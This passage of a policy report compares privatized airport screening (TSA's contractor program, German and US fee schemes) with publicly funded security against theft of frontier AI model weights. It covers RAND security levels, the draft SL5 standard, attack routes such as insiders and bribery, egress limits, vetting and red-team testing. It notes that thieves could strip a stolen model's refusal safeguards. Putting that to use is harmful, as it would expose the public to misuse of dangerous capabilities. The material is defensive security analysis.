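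Under German law, the fee should cover the cost of screening, up to the cap, so when traffic falls each remaining passenger has to carry more of the fixed costs. At police-run Stuttgart the fee was €6.06 in 2019, when the airport had 12.7 million passengers. In its lobbying brief *STR Politikbrief kompakt* (2023), the airport calculated that covering the cost would take €13.07 in 2024, with about 9 million passengers. Had the total bill stayed the same, the drop in passengers would have raised the fee to about €8.55. Lost traffic therefore accounts for roughly a third of the increase and a bigger bill for the rest. The government pointed to general inflation, high wage settlements and tenders held during the pandemic.

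The cap shifts part of this cost back to taxpayers. Until the end of 2024 it was €10, and the federal government paid anything above that, according to Lufthansa Group, which opposed raising the limit. The cap is now €15 and will rise to €20 in 2028, according to Omnilex's copy of the fee ordinance, the *Luftsicherheitsgebührenverordnung*. These increases move costs from the government to airlines and their passengers.

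CBP's customers have no cap on the price of overtime. The average hourly price rose from about $116 in 2014 to $179 in 2025, and they paid the full increase. But they can buy fewer hours, and in 2020, when the pandemic cut air travel, they bought 62 percent fewer than the year before. German airlines couldn't cut back in this way because the checkpoints had to stay open. CBP can sell extra hours only because Congress and ordinary fees already pay for the basic service, so the program is a model for adding to public security, not for replacing it.

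The right to leave has been used mostly in the United States. Bozeman went back to federal screeners in less than three months because TSA already had a national workforce, procedures and pay scales. To make the same switch, Canada would first have to hire and train about 9,000 people.

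## Could the same arrangement protect AI developers?

Training a leading AI model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and an intruder who copies the weights gets the model without paying for the training. Theft could also harm the public. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, a thief could remove the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests and spread the altered copy widely, and a rival state that stole the weights could erase years of technological lead.

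The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights as of December 2025, though leading AI companies had reported other breaches. The lack of a confirmed theft is only mildly reassuring, because a capable state would try to copy the weights without anyone noticing.

The usual scale for measuring this kind of security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research organization RAND. It defines five security levels by the attackers a developer could probably stop.

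| Level | Attackers the developer could probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by the leading cyber powers |
| SL5 | Those powers' top-priority operations |

The RAND study counted 38 distinct ways to attack AI model weights, ranging from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins, according to Irregular's summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*. Irregular is a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND study.

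The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, published a first draft of a standard in March 2026. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, who might spend years and up to $1 billion on one operation. An airport screener usually faces one traveler at a time, and almost no travelers are attackers.

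Thieves may target an AI developer's training methods as well as its model weights. A few lines of code can reveal a method that took years to find, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that an employee can give some methods away in a short conversation. The paper lists 44 ways to steal such knowledge and proposes a separate five-level scale for protecting it.

### How secure are developers now, and what would more security cost?

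Companies do not publish the security level they have reached. Thiergart, who co-leads the task force, estimated in a May 2025 conference talk that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving toward a solid SL3, while a few were starting on SL4 and some were much further behind (Thiergart 2025, *Security*). This was her informal judgment, and it is now well over a year old.

AI developers' published commitments were cautious at the time. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the list of attackers covered by the ASL-3 standard of Anthropic, a leading developer. The list includes criminal groups, corporate spies, the company's own employees, and state programs that attack widely without singling out a target. Anthropic expected to need a higher standard later to protect against theft by states.

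Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* criticized two other developers' 2025 plans. Google DeepMind planned only Security Level 2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI did not commit to any specific security measures for models that raised the risk of biological or chemical terrorism.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy to separate what it would do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company argued that some of its old commitments made sense only if competitors matched them, because it might otherwise fall behind. Blockchain News reports that Anthropic cited RAND's judgment that SL5 is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from the national security community. Nevo, who led the RAND study, writes that no existing facility can both run leading AI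 systems at full capacity and defend them against a state's top-priority attack, which supports the judgment even if Anthropic is using it as an excuse.

Developers pay for nearly all of this themselves. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests the major American developers' models before release under voluntary agreements and had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026. But CAISI mainly examines the models rather than protecting them from theft.

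Few people have estimated the cost of SL5. Nevo estimates that building full-scale SL5 data centers would cost "tens of billions" of dollars. By comparison, San Francisco's new screening contract is worth $803 million.

Developers would also lose research time. Thiergart told her audience that dividing information as strictly as secret government programs do would reduce AI companies' productivity too much, and that security clearances take too long for the industry. Following government practice would mean moving engineers to remote sites, and she doubted they would go.

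The draft standard shows where some of this lost time would come from. It puts the weights in "enclaves", each inside a single building, on a network with no outside connection. Nobody can run code there until someone has tested and signed it. A physical limit on outgoing data would slow a thief even if every other defense failed. At a limit of one megabit per second, copying out one terabyte of weights would take about 93 days.

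The limit would slow the developer down too. Some developers may want to train one model across several sites, which requires the sites to exchange large updates. Under the draft, developers would have to carry any data above the limit on encrypted disks, and the task force concedes that this may make such training infeasible.

### Who has proposed public money?

Nevo makes the most direct case for public funding. Nevo argues that developers spend too little on security because most of the harm from a theft would fall on other people, and because a company that spends heavily when its competitors don't loses ground to them. Nevo wants the Department of Defense or the Department of Energy to lead construction of SL5 data centers, which the government would own and public-private partnerships would run, much as they run the Energy Department's national laboratories.

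That would give the government a bigger role than it has in the SPP, because the developer would have to move its work into a government building. Nevo would begin with small pilot sites that run finished models but don't train new ones. Government teams would also attack important AI systems every quarter, using physical break-ins and software flaws that nobody else knows about.

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) sets out four options, based on a study of seven American security programs and interviews with 17 experts. Congress could impose standards on high-risk developers, agencies could buy AI only from developers that meet a standard, or the industry could certify itself. Under all three, developers would bear the burden of complying. Under the fourth option, the government would help developers that wanted it, for example with free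 attack exercises and checks on staff. The RAND team expected mandatory standards to bring the most security and the heaviest burden.

Thiergart suggested funding, attack exercises by intelligence agencies, and rewards such as cheaper electricity or exemptions from building rules for developers that reach a given security level.

Congress has mostly asked for advice. The *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act*, a House bill introduced in June 2025, would have directed the National Security Agency (NSA) to identify any security levels that need substantial government involvement, and to describe a hypothetical project to build advanced AI in a secure government setting (U.S. Congress 2025). The defense authorization act of December 2025 directs the NSA to write guidance against theft and sabotage by foreign states, Lawfare reports. It also orders security standards for companies that sell AI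 to the Defense Department. Those companies might recover some of their security costs through the prices they charge the department, so the act could indirectly lead to a little public funding.

Some writers want closer ties between the government and AI developers but don't specify who should pay. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that companies may need support from intelligence and security agencies at the top of SL4 and at SL5. An essay in *War on the Rocks* (2025) says the government should treat developers as strategic national assets.

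Others doubt that the government should be involved. Mitch and colleagues summarize the objections: developers already have the money, skill and incentive to protect their property, and strict rules could shut out small firms or help competitors in China. Developers may also refuse government testers, for fear of exposing trade secrets or attracting regulators. But they do want some help from the government. Anthropic, for example, has asked for technical standards and faster security clearances.

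Nobody appears to have proposed the SPP as a model for AI security. TSA described the program in 2008 as unique within the federal government, so people looking for precedents in other agencies would have had no reason to come across it. The comparison below is this report's own, and no AI developer or government agency has responded to it.

### Who would play each part?

| Role | At an airport | At an AI developer |
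|---|---|---|
| Writes the standard | TSA | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), with the NSA |
| Pays the company | TSA | An agency that Congress funds for this, perhaps the Department of Energy |
| Employs the staff | A company from TSA's pre-qualified pool | A company from a similar pool |
| Represents the government on site | Federal Security Director | A federal security official with access to the whole site |
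| Tests the defenses in secret | TSA | NSA, military or homeland security testers |
| Decides whether to join | Airport | Developer |

NIST has already started on the first job with *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft published for comment in July. The draft is voluntary for private firms and lays the groundwork for later guidelines, according to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). NIST writes standards but doesn't enforce them, so another agency would have to check that a contractor followed them.

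The government could assign testing to an agency other than the one that awards the contract, so the testers would have no stake in the contractor's success. Frankfurt's police are similarly independent of the screening companies.

The argument for using private staff is stronger for AI than for airports. TSA could hire and train its own screeners in 2002, but most American experts in AI security work outside the government, and federal teams are small and overstretched, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025). A contractor could pay market salaries to people the civil service would struggle to hire.

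A shortage would hurt testing most. An undercover tester can test a checkpoint in minutes, but Mitch and colleagues describe an exercise in which the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, spent eight months posing as a foreign state inside another federal agency's network. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) counts roughly five leading developers. One such exercise a year at each would take 40 months of team time, so CISA would need four teams doing nothing else. Nevo's quarterly exercises would take more than 13 teams, unless each was much shorter. CISA lost some of these testers in early 2025, and the military's teams were already short of staff.

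### Which parts of the job could a contractor do?

Guarding entrances is the part of an AI developer's security most like airport screening. Under the draft SL5 standard, people would enter through vestibules that stop anyone from following close behind, and rooms that hold protected information would need two vetted people present. A contractor could staff the entrances, search people for storage devices and escort visitors. Unlike airport screeners, its guards would search mainly for things people carry out.

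A staffing company on a five-year contract could not add the security features the draft requires of buildings, because they have to go into the plans years ahead. The draft calls for the construction rules that American intelligence agencies use for their most secret rooms, with shielding so that nobody outside can pick up signals from the machines. It also lets the developer's own chief security officer approve the building. Because public money would be involved, the resident federal official should probably do that instead, so that the developer isn't inspecting itself.

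Vetting staff would need the government's help, because a contractor can interview applicants and call their references but cannot search intelligence files for links to a foreign spy agency. The draft sets out five levels of vetting, and the task force still lists as an open question whether private vetting can be good enough for SL5.

Mitch and colleagues suggest three ways for the government to help:

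- It could give full security clearances to researchers in sensitive jobs, but only US citizens are eligible, and the agency that handles clearances has a backlog.
- It could investigate people without clearing them, and let the developer decide what to do with the findings. This could cover foreign researchers but would need new legal authority.
- It could check names against security databases and return a simple pass or fail.

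The government already does the last of these for port workers through a credential that TSA helps run. A similar check at chemical plants found at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism.

A contractor could require its guards to be US citizens or nationals, as the screening companies do for their screeners. But a developer could not apply the same rule to its researchers because, according to Thiergart, an extremely high share of the industry's technical staff are not citizens.

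A contractor could also watch the network around the clock and respond to intrusions. Monitoring is harder at an AI developer than at an ordinary company. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) finds that the usual techniques may be infeasible at the speed data moves between AI chips, and that stopping to contain an intruder wastes expensive computing time. If a training run costs $5 million a day, a three-day stop for a false alarm costs $15 million.

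Someone has to decide whether to halt a training run during a security incident. The developer would lose money by stopping, so it would be slow to do so, while a contractor that bore none of the cost might stop too readily. At an airport, the Federal Security Director takes charge of a security incident. A contract with an AI developer would need to state in advance who can halt a run and whether the government pays for a false alarm.

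No staffing company could redesign the hardware. SL5 needs chips that protect the weights even after an attacker has taken over the computer around them. According to the draft, NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depend on the computer's main processor for some of this protection, and chip makers don't design against an attacker who can physically reach the machine. Manufacturers would need years to close those gaps, perhaps with the research funding that Nevo proposes. TSA handles a similar division between staffing and equipment by supplying the screening machines itself, but the government could hardly choose a developer's chips without affecting what models the developer can build.

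The last part is limiting what the developer's own researchers can do. A contractor could supply the second person who has to approve a sensitive operation, if that person understood the work well enough to know when to refuse. The limits would still slow research, and although federal money can pay for guards, it can't easily compensate a company for releasing a model three months after its competitor.

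A contract like TSA's could pay for people to guard, interview, monitor and approve. Labor is about three-quarters of the estimated cost of federal screening, so a staffing contract covers most of what an airport needs. But at an AI developer aiming for SL5, much of the cost would probably come from chips, buildings and lost time.

### Where the comparison is weak

#### Airports have to be screened anyway

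An airport that leaves the SPP gets federal screeners under the same rules, but a developer that declined to join would keep whatever security it already had. The developers most worried about theft would probably be the first to apply, and the careless ones might stay out. IFP, the think tank that published Nevo's essay, says leading developers have resisted higher requirements.

The government could still let developers choose their provider but make the standard compulsory, which is closer to how airports work. It could also require the standard only of developers that sell to federal agencies, though this would miss companies that don't.

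#### Nobody knows what it should cost

TSA judges bids against the cost of its own screeners. No federal agency protects AI developers, so there is no equivalent figure. Early contracts could pay the contractor's allowable costs, as some of TSA's did, while the government learned what the work requires. The government would bear any overruns at first, but it could use the cost records to write fixed-price contracts later.

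Developers already buy security, so federal funding could replace some of their own spending. Suppose a developer spends $100 million a year on guards and monitoring, and a federal contract then provides $250 million worth. If the developer stops its own spending, the public pays $250 million for $150 million of extra protection. The SPP did not have this problem because the government was already paying for screening. A contract could require the developer to keep spending what it spent before, but federal money could still replace increases the developer had planned.

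#### The procedures are not settled

TSA gives screening companies written procedures that thousands of federal screeners already follow. The SL5 standard is at version 0.1, and its main unresolved questions include whether anyone can secure long-distance links between sites against a state. A company could promise to follow such a standard, but the government would have trouble proving that the company had failed to do so.

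This objection is weaker for SL3 and SL4. RAND described specific measures for those levels, and when Mitch and colleagues compared 126 measures for SL2 to SL4 with existing standards, they listed only some as lacking an explicit standard. The government could start contracts at SL3 or SL4 and pay for research on SL5 separately. The drawback is that the threat from states is the main reason for public involvement, and SL3 would not stop a serious attempt by a state.

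#### Developers may not want outsiders near their secrets

An airport screener who loses interest may miss a knife but has access to little worth stealing, whereas a guard or network monitor at an AI developer could become a spy. Nevo's list of attack routes includes vendors with access to information, as well as bribery, extortion and planted job candidates. The algorithmic insights RAND warns about add to the risk, because a guard who glimpses a screen could learn something valuable.

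Developers already trust some outsiders, such as companies that run data centers for them. Guards at the outer doors don't need to see any research, and the developer could insist that its own staff do the monitoring inside the enclaves. Banning the same contractor's staff from working for two competing developers would also help, but may be difficult because so few companies are qualified. Even in the SPP, one company will soon hold the contracts at the two largest airports.

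Government testers raise the same worry. Mitch and colleagues suggest starting with exercises in which the testers work openly with the developer's security team, so that each side learns what the other will do with the information. These exercises would test security less well than secret ones, but a developer is more likely to allow them.

#### Taxpayers would be subsidizing rich companies

Suppose, using invented figures, that better security costs $300 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of theft from 3 percent to 1 percent. A theft would cost the developer $5 billion and everyone else $45 billion. The lower risk is worth $100 million a year to the developer, so it would not spend the $300 million by itself. The rest of the public gains $900 million a year. If the government paid $200 million of the yearly cost, the developer would break even and the rest of the public would gain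 $700 million after covering the government's share.

This shows that the security is worth its cost, but not that taxpayers should pay for it. A law could require the developer to spend the whole $300 million, which would give the public the same protection without public spending. American nuclear plants already have to meet federal security standards. The case for public money therefore depends on whether the cost would put a developer at a disadvantage to foreign competitors, or whether Congress would refuse to pass the law. That case is easier to make for a small developer than for a rich one.

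The government could also provide the security and charge developers for it. Air travelers pay a fee toward screening, and American businesses pay for extra hours from federal customs officers. A fee, perhaps based on how much computing power a developer uses for training, could fund the contractors without a subsidy. Every large developer would have to pay it, because otherwise those that joined would still be at a disadvantage.

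### What to copy from the airports, and what to change

An agency protecting AI developers would have no staff of its own to fall back on, so bidders could ignore a price ceiling like TSA's. Even an effective ceiling would not show whether a low bid meant too few staff, which was the dispute at Kansas City. Before comparing prices for a contract to guard model weights, the agency could require companies to pass a practical test, such as stopping a team of hired intruders at another site. Once it has enough cost records to set a ceiling, it should include all the government's costs and update the figure whenever it asks for extra work, which TSA did not do until after the 2015 audit.

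Before it signs the first contract, the agency should also decide what to measure. Testers could attack a site before the contractor arrives and again a year later, in exercises of similar difficulty, to provide the before-and-after comparison that is missing for airports. A good result would show that the site had improved against the testers, but not that it could stop an attack by a state.

Publishing the results would be harder than for airports, because an average over four or five developers would reveal a lot about each one. The agency could publish how many tests it ran and what share of serious weaknesses the developers fixed on time, and give the full results to Congress and GAO. But the public would then have to rely on other people's summaries, as it does with airport screening.

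The AI program would need funding that continues through a lapse in appropriations, because a foreign intelligence service can learn from the news when a lapse will begin and could time an operation to it. Congress could provide money that stays available for several years, as it did for air marshals in 2025. The same money should cover the resident official and the testers, who might otherwise go unpaid, as TSA's own staff at San Francisco did.

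Security companies would probably ask for a cap on their liability, as the airport screening companies did. The SAFETY Act may not help them, since it covers acts of terrorism and a quiet theft by a foreign state might not qualify. Congress could write a new cap tied to the insurance a company can reasonably buy, and remove it when the company has broken the agreed procedures. The developer should stay liable for its own mistakes, as airports do, or it would have less reason to stop its researchers from carrying model weights on laptops.

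Replacing a contractor would be riskier at an AI developer than at an airport. Departing guards and network monitors know where the defenses are weak, and some will be unhappy about losing their jobs. The government also has no reserve of staff for AI developers like the screeners TSA sent to western Montana. A contract would therefore need a long overlap between the old and new companies, and the developer would need to keep enough security staff of its own to run the site if both failed.
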